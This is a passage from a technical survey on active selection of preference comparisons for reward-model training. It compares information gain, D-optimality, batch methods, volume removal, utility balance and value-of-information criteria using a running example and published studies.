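| C, unknown taste | 1.0000 | 0.8648 | 0.1352 | 0.1610 |
| D, known indifference | 1.0000 | 0.9982 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |

Pair C has about 75 times the expected information gain of pair D. Nearly all of the uncertainty in D comes from the rater, and more data about the weights would not remove it. Even C yields only about an eighth of a bit, because raters will still often pick the answer with the less popular tone if tone matters as much as a typical draw from the beliefs suggests.

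Houlsby and colleagues also give a formula that needs no sampling. It applies to the probit model, which replaces the logistic function with the cumulative normal distribution Φ. If the score gap has mean m and variance s² under current beliefs, the gain is approximately

h(Φ(m/√(s² + 1))) − (c/√(s² + c²)) · exp(−m²/(2(s² + c²))), with c = √(π ln 2 / 2) ≈ 1.04.

Dividing score gaps by 1.70 makes the probit curve closely match the logistic one. The formula then gives 0.129 bits for C and 0.022 for B, which is accurate enough to rank them.

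### How it relates to D-optimality

The last column of the table is close to the information gain because the two criteria are nearly the same when beliefs are normal. The entropy of a normal distribution with covariance V is ½ log det V plus a constant, so reducing entropy means reducing the determinant. Huan and colleagues show that the two criteria coincide exactly when observations are linear in θ with normal noise. For choices, the Laplace approximation gives

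EIG(z) ≈ ½ log₂(1 + p(1 − p) zᵀVz).

The approximation is within 4% for B but about a fifth too high for C. It evaluates p(1 − p) at even odds, where the factor is largest, but the true gap in C is probably some way from zero. Averaging the D gain over the prior, as Chaloner and Verdinelli proposed, lowers the estimate for C to 0.135 and removes almost all of the error.

The error grows as the score gap becomes more uncertain. If the gap has mean zero and a standard deviation of 3.5, the formula gives an information gain of one bit, while the real gain is about half a bit. At larger standard deviations, the formula's result exceeds one bit, the maximum a choice between two answers can provide. D-optimality is therefore a good substitute once developers know most score gaps to within a unit or two, but early in a project it can overstate the value of the most uncertain pairs.

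### Filling a batch

When developers need a whole batch, the easy method is to score every pair separately and send raters the highest-scoring ones. If the pool holds a hundred pairs like C, they all tie for the highest score and fill a batch of a hundred. Their separate scores add up to 13.5 bits, but the hundred answers together provide only about 2.2 bits, because they all concern the weight on tone and each adds less information about it than the one before.

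*Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) proves what the difference consists of. The sum of the separate gains exceeds the joint gain by

Σᵢ H(yᵢ) − H(y₁, …, y_b),

which measures how strongly the b answers depend on one another under current beliefs. Answers that developers can partly predict from each other get counted more than once.

Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, avoid the double counting by scoring the batch as a whole:

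EIG(z₁, …, z_b) = H(y₁, …, y_b) − Σᵢ E_θ[H(yᵢ | θ)].

Under this rule, a second copy of C adds 0.113 bits instead of 0.135. Replacing a third of the hundred C-like pairs with pairs like B raises the joint gain from about 2.2 bits to about 2.4. BatchBALD builds the batch greedily, one item at a time, and the theorem of Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher again guarantees at least 63% of the best possible joint gain. The joint entropy is hard to compute because it sums over every pattern of answers, and there are 1,024 patterns for ten comparisons and more than a billion for thirty. Kirsch and colleagues computed it exactly for roughly the first four items in a batch and estimated it by sampling after that.

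They tested the method on image labelling. In one experiment they tripled MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by adding two slightly noisy copies of every image, and labelled images in batches of ten. Choosing the ten images with the highest separate scores did worse than choosing at random, while joint scoring still worked well. On the original MNIST, the median run needed 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy with joint scoring and 250 with separate scoring.

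Digits have nearly unambiguous labels, so a second copy of an image adds almost no information. Preferences are noisier, so repeating a question is less wasteful because it averages out some of the noise. The second copy of C has 84% of the value of the first. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) gives an example with noisy labels in which BatchBALD still selects two similar points, and treats this as a failure to distinguish uncertainty in the model from noise in the labels. But some of that repetition may be sensible if the noisy question is also the one developers know least about.

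Robotics researchers often keep a batch varied with methods that take less computation. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) recommends a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets that favours sets whose members are both high-scoring and unlike each other. Simpler methods start from a shortlist of high-scoring queries. One of these, successive elimination, finds the two most similar queries on the shortlist, drops the one with the lower score, and repeats until the batch is the right size. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), which describes a software library for preference learning, reports that successive elimination often needs the fewest queries of the simpler methods. Unlike greedy D-optimal selection, all of these methods require someone to choose a measure of distance between queries.

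### Four shortcuts

Information gain requires a distribution over reward weights, but an ordinary reward model provides only one set of weights. Several common rules need less than a full distribution, or use the distribution more crudely.

Entropy sampling keeps the first term of the information gain and drops the second. It picks the pairs with the highest h(p̄), those with forecasts closest to fifty-fifty, and needs only a single reward model. Huan and colleagues point out that dropping the second term is harmless if it is the same for every design. It would be the same if raters reported the score gap itself with noise of constant size. When raters report choices, the noise depends on the gap, so the omitted term can determine the ranking. In the running example, entropy sampling can't separate C from D and puts A only 0.2% behind them. It ranks B last, although B carries eleven times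 as much information as D and more than 170 times as much as A.

Houlsby and colleagues compared entropy sampling with BALD in simulations with a flexible classifier. On an artificial dataset with a block of randomly labelled points on the boundary between two classes, entropy sampling did poorly because it kept selecting those noisy points. On a dataset without noise, the two rules were equivalent. On many real datasets, entropy sampling did about as well as BALD, which they took as a sign that those datasets contained little noise. The harm from using entropy sampling therefore depends on how many of the 50–50 forecasts in a pool reflect indifference among raters.

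Volume removal comes from robotics, where Sadigh and colleagues introduced it in 2017. It treats each answer as ruling out part of the space of reward functions. After an answer q, the rule multiplies the belief in each θ by P(q | θ), the probability of that answer under θ, and leaves out the usual rescaling that makes beliefs sum to one. The mass lost is 1 − p̄_q, where p̄_q is the average probability of q. Averaged over the possible answers, the expected loss is

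Σ_q p̄_q(1 − p̄_q) = 1 − Σ_q p̄_q².

For two answers, the expected volume removed is 2p̄(1 − p̄), which rises and falls with the entropy h(p̄), so volume removal and entropy sampling rank ordinary pairs the same way. Both rules also agree with information gain if raters never make mistakes, because each answer then eliminates every reward function that contradicts it. A noisy answer may instead reduce the belief in every reward function by the same proportion, which removes a lot of volume but provides no information.

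Ensemble disagreement, the rule Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, picks the pairs on which several reward models differ most. If the models behave like draws from the developers' beliefs, the variance of their predicted probabilities is higher for C than for D, because every model predicts close to 50% for D. For small disagreements, information gain is proportional to this variance divided by p̄(1 − p̄). Variance alone therefore undervalues pairs with fairly predictable answers, such as B. C has fourteen times the variance of B but only seven times the information gain.

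If each model only votes for a winner, half the models will vote each way on D, just as they do on C, and the rule loses its advantage. Houlsby and colleagues make this objection to query by committee, an older method that counts votes and ignores the models' confidence. The size of the ensemble also matters, because with three models, chance alone would put B ahead of C about one time in fifteen, even if the models were perfect draws from the beliefs. APReL includes a related rule that looks for two plausible sets of weights that disagree strongly, then shows the rater the best behaviour under each. In the running example, the two sets would differ mainly in the sign of the weight on tone, so the rater would see a pair like C.

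Maximum predicted difference, the opposite of entropy sampling, picks the pairs with the widest predicted score gap, |z·θ̂|, where θ̂ is the current estimate. The argument for it is that raters should find these pairs easy and so mislabel few of them. In the example it chooses B, then A, and ranks the most informative pair last, tied with D. It also favours pairs whose answers developers can already predict. B is a tolerable choice only because the size of its gap is still uncertain. If the predicted gap were 6 with the same uncertainty, the answer would provide well under a thousandth of a bit of information.

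| Pair | Entropy of forecast (bits) | Expected volume removed | Variance of predicted probability | Predicted score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, near-copy | 0.998 | 0.499 | 0.00004 | 0.1 |
| B, predicted clear win | 0.555 | 0.225 | 0.0032 | 2 |
| C, unknown taste | 1 | 0.5 | 0.043 | 0 |
| D, known indifference | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0006 | 0 |

### Why identical answers maximise volume removal

The flaw in volume removal goes beyond a failure to separate C from D. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that when the rater picks the best of K options, a query whose options are all identical gets the highest possible score under volume removal.

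The proof is short. The average probabilities p̄_q of the K answers add up to one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

1 = (Σ_q p̄_q)² ≤ K Σ_q p̄_q²,

so Σ_q p̄_q² is at least 1/K and the expected volume removed is at most 1 − 1/K. If all the options are identical, the rater picks each with probability 1/K whatever the weights are. Every p̄_q is then 1/K and the score is exactly 1 − 1/K. (The printed proof squares the probabilities before averaging them over beliefs, but the same bound holds.) The rater's choice leaves the beliefs unchanged, so the information gain is zero, the lowest value it can take.

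Volume removal gives its top score to every query with an even average forecast, so a query with identical options ties with good ones. Bıyık and colleagues compare two extreme questions. In the first, both options are equally good under every plausible reward function. In the second, half of the plausible reward functions strongly favour one option and half the other. Both questions get the same score, though only the second yields any information, a full bit. The second is also easy for people to answer, whatever their preferences. The researchers conclude that volume removal worked in earlier studies because the search for the best query usually got stuck at a local optimum before it reached the useless global one.

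### Tests with robots and people

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks: a simple linear system, a car driving near another vehicle, a robot tossing an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm reaching past obstacles. For each task they drew 100 random reward functions to serve as simulated users. Each method chose from 500,000 randomly generated pairs of behaviours and represented beliefs with 100 samples. They measured how closely the sampled weights matched the direction of the true ones. Information gain learned faster on all four tasks. Its questions also led to fewer wrong answers than volume removal's, especially early on, and slightly fewer than random questions.

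The simulated users answered according to the noise model that the criterion assumed, so the researchers also recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a real Fetch robot. Participants first ranked the task's features by importance, to encourage consistent answers. Each then answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each method, without knowing which method had produced which question.

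Participants rated the questions chosen by information gain as easier in all three settings, with statistically significant differences. Volume removal produced several questions in which they could not tell the options apart. Information gain largely avoided these, and the difference was significant in driving and tossing. At the end of those two tasks, participants watched one behaviour optimised for each learned reward function and significantly preferred the one from information gain. The researchers skipped this step for the Fetch robot because optimising its movements would have taken too long.

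These results are good evidence that volume removal asks people needlessly hard questions, but weaker evidence that information gain saves labels in general. The study with people did not test random questions for comparison, and the rewards in the driving, tossing and Fetch simulations had only four features each, while the last layer of a language model has thousands.

The remedy also relies on a correct model of rater noise, as Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge. Information gain subtracts the model's estimate of the rater's uncertainty, so an error in that estimate makes the score wrong. If the model overstated raters' sensitivity to score gaps by a factor of ten, pair D would appear to carry 0.135 bits instead of 0.0018, and raters would spend their time on bullet points.

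### An "about equal" answer and a rule for stopping

Forcing raters to choose between indistinguishable options produces labels that are little better than coin flips. Bıyık and colleagues therefore added a third answer, "about equal". Their model has a parameter δ for the smallest difference that a person notices. With a score gap g,

P(first) = 1/(1 + e^(δ − g)), P(second) = 1/(1 + e^(δ + g)),

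P(about equal) = (e^(2δ) − 1) · P(first) · P(second).

Setting δ to zero gives the Bradley–Terry model. The simulations use δ = 1, so raters answer "about equal" 46% of the time when the gap is zero and 22% of the time when it is 2.

The third answer partly fixes the flaw in volume removal. Identical options no longer get the top score, because the three answers are not equally likely. Pair C now scores higher than D, at 0.66 to 0.64. The third answer also raises C's information gain from 0.135 to 0.170 bits, while D's stays at about 0.002. In the simulations, both methods learned faster with the extra answer, and information gain was still the faster of the two.

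Part of that improvement could come from having fewer wrong labels. To check, the researchers ran a version that discarded every "about equal" response. Learning slowed on three of the four tasks, so the responses were informative. In another test, each simulated user had a different δ, unknown to the learner, and the "about equal" option still helped. Participants in the user studies had to pick one option or the other, so none of this evidence comes from people.

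The same paper proposes a rule for when to stop asking. Each question has a cost c(z), in bits, and questioning stops once EIG(z) − c(z) is negative for every available question. Suppose each label in the running example costs 0.01 bits and the pool has plenty of pairs of every kind. Under the D-optimal approximation, with the choice probabilities held at their initial values, developers would collect about 68 labels on pairs like C, 34 on pairs like B, and none on A or D. Bıyık and colleagues tested the rule with a cost that was lower for questions in which one feature differs much more than the rest. They set the level of the cost using 100 simulated users. With 100 new simulated users, the rule stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest.

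Their proof that the rule is optimal assumes that no later question can be worth more than the best question is now. This is true on average when the questions are fixed in advance, but here each question depends on the answers so far, and an answer can raise the value of the next question. Suppose one question, worth 0.88 bits, reveals which of two follow-up questions the rater can answer reliably. The follow-ups are worth 0.7 and 0.3 bits now, but the right one will be worth a full bit once developers know which it is. If each question must yield 0.9 bits to justify asking it, the rule stops immediately, although two questions would yield 1.88 bits, more than the 1.8 needed to justify both.

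The same difficulty affects the choice of questions. The 2019 paper claimed that picking the most informative question at each step comes provably close to the best possible sequence. In the journal version, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), Bıyık, Losey and colleagues say that information gain has no such guarantee, because the value of a question can rise as answers come in. Volume removal has one, but only for the volume removed, which they concede is a weak indication of how well the robot learns.

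## When a close comparison is worth asking

The rules for choosing pairs disagree most about close comparisons, and pairs A, C and D of the running example are close for different reasons. The answers in A are almost the same, and those in D differ in a way raters hardly care about. C looks even only because the developers don't know what tone raters like. More labels will probably move the forecast for C, but not the forecasts for A and D.

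Developers can tell pair C from pair D by showing each pair to many raters. If the true weight on tone is 1, about 73 of every 100 raters will prefer the same answer in pair C. Between 45 and 55 of every 100 should prefer each answer in pair D.

### Even odds or a wide gap

Close comparisons give the most Fisher information when every pair in the pool has a feature difference of the same length and the developers care equally about every direction. Only the factor p(1 − p) then differs between pairs, and it is largest at even odds. Information falls slowly at first as the odds move away from even. A pair with 75% odds carries three quarters of the information of an even pair, while one with 92% odds carries about 30%.

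Two answers can differ a lot and still be equally likely to be chosen. Suppose raters put a weight of 2 on correctness and 1 on formality. If one answer is one unit more correct and two units less formal than the other, raters are equally likely to choose either. Doubling both differences keeps the odds even and quadruples the information from the comparison. For attributes with two levels each, *Optimal 2^K Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* (Nyarko, 2019) shows that if raters are indifferent in every comparison, the best pairs for estimating the separate weights differ in every attribute shown. With ten attributes, such pairs carry ten times as much information about each weight as pairs that differ in only one. But raters find it hard to weigh many differences at once, which makes the estimates less valid, so researchers often show only some of the attributes.

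The answer changes when the developers want to learn a single weight b and can make the difference t in that feature as large as they like. The score gap is then u = bt, and the Fisher information about b is

t²p(1 − p) = u²p(1 − p)/b².

At an exact tie this is zero, although volume removal gives identical answers its top score. For very wide gaps it is also close to zero, because p(1 − p) shrinks faster than u² grows. To find the best gap, differentiate u²p(1 − p) with respect to u, which gives

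u p(1 − p) [2 − u(2p − 1)].

The slope is zero when u(2p − 1) = 2. Since u(2p − 1) rises steadily with u, the only positive solution is u = 2.399, where p = σ(2.399) ≈ 0.917. The best question is therefore one that raters answer the same way about 92% of the time.

The table shows how many labels the developers would need to estimate b with a standard error of 10%.

| Score gap u | Chance that the better answer wins | u²p(1 − p) | Labels needed |
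|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.0025 | 40,100 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.059 | 1,702 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 509 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.439 | 228 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.283 | 354 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.089 | 1,126 |

The curve is fairly flat near the top, so any gap between 1.5 and 3.5 gives at least three quarters of the maximum information. The "moderate" reward differences that Shen and colleagues recommend can therefore correspond to anything from 82% to 97% agreement, at least for a single weight. Near ties are very poor questions for this purpose, since a gap of 0.1 takes 176 times as many labels as a gap of 2.4 for the same precision.

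### Utility balance in market research

Market researchers were already debating this in the 1990s. They ask people to choose between products that differ in price and other attributes, then fit the same kind of logistic model to estimate how much weight people give each attribute. Designers had traditionally built the questions as if every weight were zero. Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs*, argued that designers with a reasonable guess at the weights should use it to make the options in each question more equally attractive, which they called utility balance. Across five designs, this cut the number of respondents needed for a given precision by 10% to 50%. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, describe one of the improved designs, in which 11 of the 15 pairs were balanced,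 compared with none in the original, and efficiency was 33% higher.

Transport researchers came to nearly the opposite view. In *Anything You Can Do, We Can Do Better*, Toner, Grant-Muller and colleagues concluded that choices close to 50–50 are not desirable, and noted that H. F. Gunn had warned against even choices in 1981. They derived the gap of 2.399 by minimising the variance of one weight at a time, and called the corresponding choice probabilities, 0.917 and 0.083, the "magic P's". They also showed that with n choices, the t ratio (an estimate divided by its standard error) can be at most about 0.66√n.

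Both sides can be right, because they were optimising different things. Toner and colleagues wanted the best estimate of a single weight, while a designer who uses D-optimality wants a good estimate of all of them. Kanninen (2002), in *Optimal Design for Multinomial Choice Experiments*, derived D-optimal designs in which one attribute, which the designer adjusts freely, steers the choice probabilities. The paired case is easy to work out. Suppose there are d weights. All but one of the features take opposite values in the two answers, in balanced combinations, and the designer sets the last feature so that every pair has a gap of u in one direction or the other. The determinant of the information matrix is then proportional to

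u² [p(1 − p)]ᵈ,

and it is largest when u(2p − 1) = 2/d.

| Number of weights d | Best score gap | Chance that the better answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 92% |
| 2 | 1.54 | 82% |
| 4 | 1.04 | 74% |
| 8 | 0.72 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 55% |
| 4,096 | 0.03 | 51% |

The factor p(1 − p) reduces the information in every direction, but a wide gap adds information in only one, the overall size of the weights. The more weights there are, the less that direction matters and the closer the best odds are to even. For the last layer of a language model, the formula almost entirely supports Huber and Zwerina. But it assumes that the designer can build answers with any combination of features. Developers who choose from a fixed pool may find that the pairs with even odds also have the smallest feature differences.

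Balancing every pair perfectly is still a mistake, however many weights there are. If z·θ is zero for every pair, then Mθ = Σ p(1 − p) z(z·θ) is zero too, so M has no inverse. Raters with strong but perfectly offsetting preferences would split evenly on every question, just like raters who toss a coin. Hauser and Toubia make the same algebraic point about questions that ask people to rate how much they prefer one product to another. Ratings have no p(1 − p) factor, so balancing the options brings no gain to offset the loss. In simulations of a popular commercial method that balances rating questions, efficiency fell by 26.5% on average, and the method biased the estimates.

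They also prove that, for paired choices under A-optimality, the best questions become more balanced as people answer more accurately. More accurate answers correspond to larger weights, and product attributes usually have fixed levels, so an ordinary difference produces too wide a gap. Suppose two attributes have weights of 6 and 5. A pair that differs by one unit in the first attribute alone has a p(1 − p) of 0.0025. If the second attribute also differs by one unit in the opposite direction, the gap falls from 6 to 1 and p(1 − p) rises to 0.197, about 80 times as much.

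Kessels (2006), in *Optimal Designs for the Measurement of Consumer Preferences*, compared designs under D-, A-, G- and V-optimality, averaging each criterion over a prior for the weights. The products had three attributes, and each design contained either 12 questions with two options or eight with three. Kessels measured balance by the entropy of people's choices given their weights, averaged over the prior. For the 12 two-option questions, this average entropy could range from 0.23 to 0.66 bits per question. All the optimal designs were moderately balanced. A-optimal designs were the most balanced, and V-optimal designs, which aim at accurate predictions, were the least.

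Kessels also built the most and least balanced designs possible. The least balanced had an efficiency of essentially zero. The most balanced could not at first identify all the weights, and it was still very inefficient after Kessels replaced some of its questions with slightly less balanced ones. This contradicts the strong form of Huber and Zwerina's claim, that good designs must be as balanced as possible, but not their finding that adding some balance improves designs that have none.

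All these calculations assume that people are equally consistent whatever the question. Toner and colleagues were able to check this in 1996, when staff at the University of Leeds answered nine paired questions about parking. The options differed in the annual cost of a permit, the time spent looking for a space and the walk to work. A standard design went to 121 people and the new one to 152. The new design was predicted to raise the t ratios of the three weights by 48% to 106%. After adjusting for sample size, the actual gains were 4% for cost, 24% for search time and 47% for walking time.

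The answers to the new questions were noisier, and the fitted weights were only about a third as large as those from the standard design. According to those weights, most of the questions had odds between about 55% and 85%, not the intended 92%. Toner and colleagues suggest that people may have struggled with numbers that weren't round, or not taken such extreme options seriously. Hauser and Toubia, by contrast, report that balanced rating questions produced 16% more response error than unbalanced ones. There is only one field experiment on each side, and the two used different kinds of question, so it isn't clear whether close or lopsided comparisons make people less consistent.

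### Ordering every pair correctly

So far the aim has been to estimate the weights. Zhao and Jun instead aim to put the two answers in the right order for every pair in the pool, with probability at least 1 − δ. They argue that close pairs should then get more labels. An error of 0.2 in the estimated gap can reverse the order of a pair whose true gap is 0.1, while even an error of 1.9 can't reverse it when the true gap is 2.

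Their criterion makes this precise. After n labels, with shares λ of the budget on the different pairs, the error in the estimated gap of pair z is, with high probability, at most a constant times

√(zᵀH⁻¹z · log(n/δ) / n),

where H is the average Fisher information per label. The order is certain to be right if this error is smaller than the true margin |z·θ|. The best shares therefore minimise the largest value, over all pairs, of

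√(zᵀH⁻¹z) / |z·θ|,

which is the prediction width divided by the margin. The numerator alone would give G-optimality. The number of labels grows with the square of this ratio.

Since nobody knows the margins in advance, Zhao and Jun's full algorithm works in rounds. It starts with a G-optimal set of questions. In each later round, it drops the pairs with clear estimated winners and computes new shares for the rest, aiming for twice the precision of the round before. At the end, it puts every question from these rounds to raters again, because the error bound is valid only when the choice of questions did not depend on the answers.

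Zhao and Jun prove that the main term in their label count is close to the best any method could achieve. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is within a factor of about 1.2 of the best if no true gap exceeds 2, and about 7 if gaps reach 4. But the total also includes the initial round, for which their formula prescribes well over 100 million labels with 100 features and 100 pairs. Like the error bounds for D-optimal methods, the theorem helps in choosing which pairs to label but not in deciding how many labels to buy.

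They also propose a greedy rule that is much easier to use. At each step it picks the pair with the largest

D(z) − |z·θ̂|,

where D(z) is the half-width of the confidence interval for the score gap and θ̂ is the current estimate of the weights. If the result is positive, the interval includes zero and the developers can't yet say which answer is better. The table applies the rule to the running example, taking two standard deviations as the half-width.

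| Pair | Half-width | Estimated margin | Half-width minus margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, near-copy | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| B, predicted clear win | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| C, unknown taste | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| D, known indifference | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Pair C comes first, as it does under D-optimality and information gain. Pair B, which D-optimality ranks second, comes last here because its winner is already clear. Pair D moves up to second because nobody knows which way the slight preference about bullet points goes.

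Zhao and Jun's greedy rule favours pairs whose order is still in doubt, and among pairs that differ in the same way it picks the one with the larger difference rather than a pair of near-copies. Pairs A and B differ only in correctness, so the ratio of width to margin is the same for both, and any evidence that settles the order of one settles the order of the other. If correctness were still in doubt, the rule would choose B, because its half-width and margin are both 20 times as large as A's. This differs from how Zhao and Jun introduce their idea, which is that pairs with small reward differences are informative because they are ambiguous.

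The paper illustrates the savings with d pairs that have no features in common, so a label on one pair provides no information about the others. The true gap is 1 for all but one of the pairs, and a small ε for the last. The number of labels a pair needs is proportional to one over its squared gap. G-optimal selection makes every interval about equally narrow, so it uses roughly 1/ε² labels on each pair, or d/ε² in all. The greedy rule stops collecting labels on each easy pair once the winner is clear, so it needs only about d + 1/ε² in all. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the total falls from 10,000 labels to 200.

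Realistic constants raise both totals but leave their ratio similar. If the developers want each gap to be at least two standard errors from zero, an easy pair needs 21 labels and the hard pair about 1,600. The greedy rule then takes about 3,700 labels in total, and equal widths about 203,000. Even under the greedy rule, 44% of the labels go to the hard pair, on which raters split 52 to 48.

### Tests on recorded and artificial preferences

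Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, a public set of people's choices between chatbot answers. They trained a linear reward on features from Gemma 2, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, which they kept fixed. The comparison covered random selection, entropy sampling, D-optimal selection and two other methods. Each method chose pairs in batches of 50, and they averaged the results over 50 runs. The greedy rule had the best accuracy on pairs held back for testing. D-optimal selection did well early and then improved slowly, while entropy sampling started slowly and nearly caught up.

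D-optimal selection may slow down because it keeps refining its estimates of gaps whose sign is already clear, which adds little to accuracy. This explanation is simpler than the researchers' own, which is that the method doesn't use the labels. The version they describe does use them, because it includes the factor p(1 − p), computed from the current estimate, which depends on the labels.

In another test, the trained reward models picked the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models scored the picks. The greedy rule did better than all five alternatives under both scoring models and at all three label budgets. Its advantage over D-optimal selection was among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

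The test of the full algorithm used artificial data with 15 features and 100 pairs. Sixty pairs had gaps between 0.61 and 1. The other 40 had gaps of only about 0.045 to 0.09, and all 40 shared one direction apart from their small component along the true weights. The practical version tested started with just 75 labels and left out the final repeat of every question. At both 10,048 and 20,000 labels, it had settled the order of more pairs than any other method, where a pair counts as settled if its estimated gap exceeds the estimated error. Entropy sampling did far worse than the rest. It used its labels on the 40 hard pairs, which provided little information about the other directions and left many of the easy pairs unsettled. A rule that simply picks pairs with forecasts near 50% can therefore fail even when the goal is to order close pairs. This experiment also used at least 100 labels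 per pair, while preference datasets for language models often have only one.

### What a mistake on a near tie costs

When a reward model picks the worse of two answers, the user loses the difference in reward between them. A mistake on a pair with a gap of 0.1 loses 0.1 units of reward, a tenth of the loss on a pair with a gap of 1. The case for labeling near ties depends on ignoring this difference and counting every wrong order as equally bad.

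In the example with 100 pairs, guessing the winner of the hard pair loses 0.05 in reward on average. About 1,600 labels reduce that loss to 0.002. For an easy pair, 21 labels reduce the average loss from 0.5 to 0.02, so each label saves more than 700 times as much reward as a label on the hard pair. Developers who never asked about the hard pair would use 44% fewer labels and lose an average of 0.05 on one pair in 100.

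The expected loss from misranking a pair is therefore greatest at an intermediate gap, because a wider gap makes a mistake less likely but more serious. If the estimated gap has a normal error with standard error s, the expected loss is the true gap times the probability of getting its sign wrong. This product is largest when the true gap is about three quarters of s.

Zhao and Jun considered measuring success by lost reward and rejected it for two reasons. The first was that earlier work with that measure had proved only worst-case guarantees, but that is a criticism of the proofs, not the measure. The second was that the measure depends only on the best answer to each prompt, so a reward model could do perfectly on it and still confuse the second-best answer with the third. This is a good reason, because reinforcement learning also uses the scores of mediocre answers. But developers could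 count mistakes on every pair and still weight each mistake by the reward it loses.

Without such a weighting, the greedy rule can use up the labeling budget on questions that hardly matter. Suppose the true weight on tone is 1 and the true weight on bullet points is 0.05. About 25 labels on pairs like C would settle the sign of the tone weight, but settling the sign of the bullet-point weight would take about 6,800 labels on pairs like D. Developers could avoid this by treating a pair as settled once its whole interval lies within 0.2 of zero, and pair D would then need no labels.

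A stronger argument for caring about small weights is that training can magnify the effect of errors in them. If the reward model has the wrong sign on bullet points, the mistake loses only 0.05 of reward on pair D, but reinforcement learning might push the language model 20 units in the wrong direction, which would lose 1. Even then, D is the wrong pair to ask about. If the pool contains two answers that differ by 20 units in bullet points, their score gap is 1, and about 22 labels are enough to settle the sign, compared with 6,800 for D. This assumes that the reward is linear over that range, which developers would have to check.

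Market researchers face the same question when they use estimates to make decisions. Toubia and Hauser (2007), in *On Managerially Efficient Experimental Designs*, point out that managers seldom act on the weights themselves. They often need to know only whether customers value a feature more than its price. The earlier paper by Hauser and Toubia gives the example of an extra part for a laptop bag. The part costs $145 to make and customers would pay $150 for it, but a survey puts its value at $142. The company would therefore leave the part out and forgo $5 on each bag.

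## Criteria that value a comparison by the decision it improves

A survey helps the laptop-bag company only if it changes whether the company adds the extra part. Likewise, developers collect raters' choices to make decisions, such as which answer to show a user, and the value of a comparison is how much it improves that decision on average. This criterion is called the expected value of information, and *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) credits it to Howard and Matheson (1984).

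Suppose the developers must pick one answer x from a set, and r(x, θ) is its reward if the true weights are θ. Without further data they pick the answer with the highest expected reward. After a rater's choice y, they update their beliefs and pick again. The expected value of information of a comparison z is the average improvement:

EVOI(z) = E_y[ maxₓ E[r(x, θ) | y] ] − maxₓ E[r(x, θ)].

This value is never negative, because the developers can always ignore the rater and keep their first pick. It is zero if they would keep that pick whatever the rater chose. It is measured in units of reward, not bits.

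In the running example, suppose the developers must choose between a formal and a casual tone. The weight on tone has mean 0 and variance 1, so both choices look equally good. One label on pair C moves the mean to 0.41 or −0.41, and following the rater then gains 0.207 on average. Knowing the weight exactly would gain 0.399, so a single label provides about half of the possible gain.

Pairs A and B are worth nothing by this measure because labeling either one would not change which answer the developers deploy. For B, they expect a weight of 2 on correctness, and even if the rater prefers the less correct answer, that expectation falls only to about 1.8, so they would still deploy the more correct answer. A label on D, used to decide whether to include bullet points, is worth 0.0025.

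### The best pair to show and the best pair to ask about

Computing this value is slow, because the developers have to search for the best answer again after every possible reply to every possible question. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, found a shortcut for systems that recommend products. Such a system can show a set S of products and let the user pick one. The expected utility of selection is the reward the user can expect from that pick:

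EUS(S) = Σ P(user picks x) · E[r(x, θ) | user picks x], summed over the products x in S.

The same set also works as a question, since the pick reveals something about the user's tastes. The expected posterior utility measures the set's value as a question by replacing the reward of the picked product with that of the best product in the whole catalogue, given the pick. It is never lower than EUS(S). Subtracting the reward of the best current recommendation from it gives the expected value of information.

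*On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) gives an example with four laptops. Half of the users care only about processor speed and half only about battery life. Two laptops are moderate on both, one is ideal for speed, and one is ideal for battery life. Each moderate laptop has an expected utility of 0.55, the highest for a single recommendation, but showing both yields only 0.6. Showing the other two yields 1.0, because every user finds an ideal laptop.

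Their main result is that if users always pick the product they like best, the best set to recommend is also the best question of that size. The proof starts from any question and replaces each product in it with the best recommendation for a user who picked that product. A user who chooses from the new set does at least as well as under the recommendations that would have followed the old question. So the best recommendation set is worth at least as much as any question, and using that set as a question is worth at least as much as recommending it. For pairs from a catalogue of n products, this result cuts the computation in an exhaustive search by a factor of n.

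The result still holds under one kind of noise, in which users pick each inferior product with the same small probability however inferior it is, if the system may also use smaller sets. It fails under the Bradley–Terry model, where the chance of a mistake depends on the gap in value between the products. A user choosing between two products with a gap of g loses g/(1 + eᵍ) on average, which peaks at 0.279 when g is 1.28. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that the best pair to recommend falls short of the best question by no more than 0.279. Pair C is worth only 0.207, so the guarantee is useless in the running example. In one of their examples with heavy noise, the best pair to recommend was worth 0.005 as a question, while the best question was worth 0.020.

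A chat assistant that shows a user two answers and keeps the preferred one fits this theory fairly well. A reward model fits it less well, because developers use the model on many prompts, and the best pair to show for one prompt may give little information about the others.

### Regret and differences in behaviour

Robotics researchers reached similar criteria by noticing that different weights often produce the same behaviour. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, describe a robot's path by its cost under the user's weights. If the robot follows path P, the best one for weights w_P, but the user's true weights are w_Q, the regret is

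cost of P under w_Q / lowest possible cost under w_Q.

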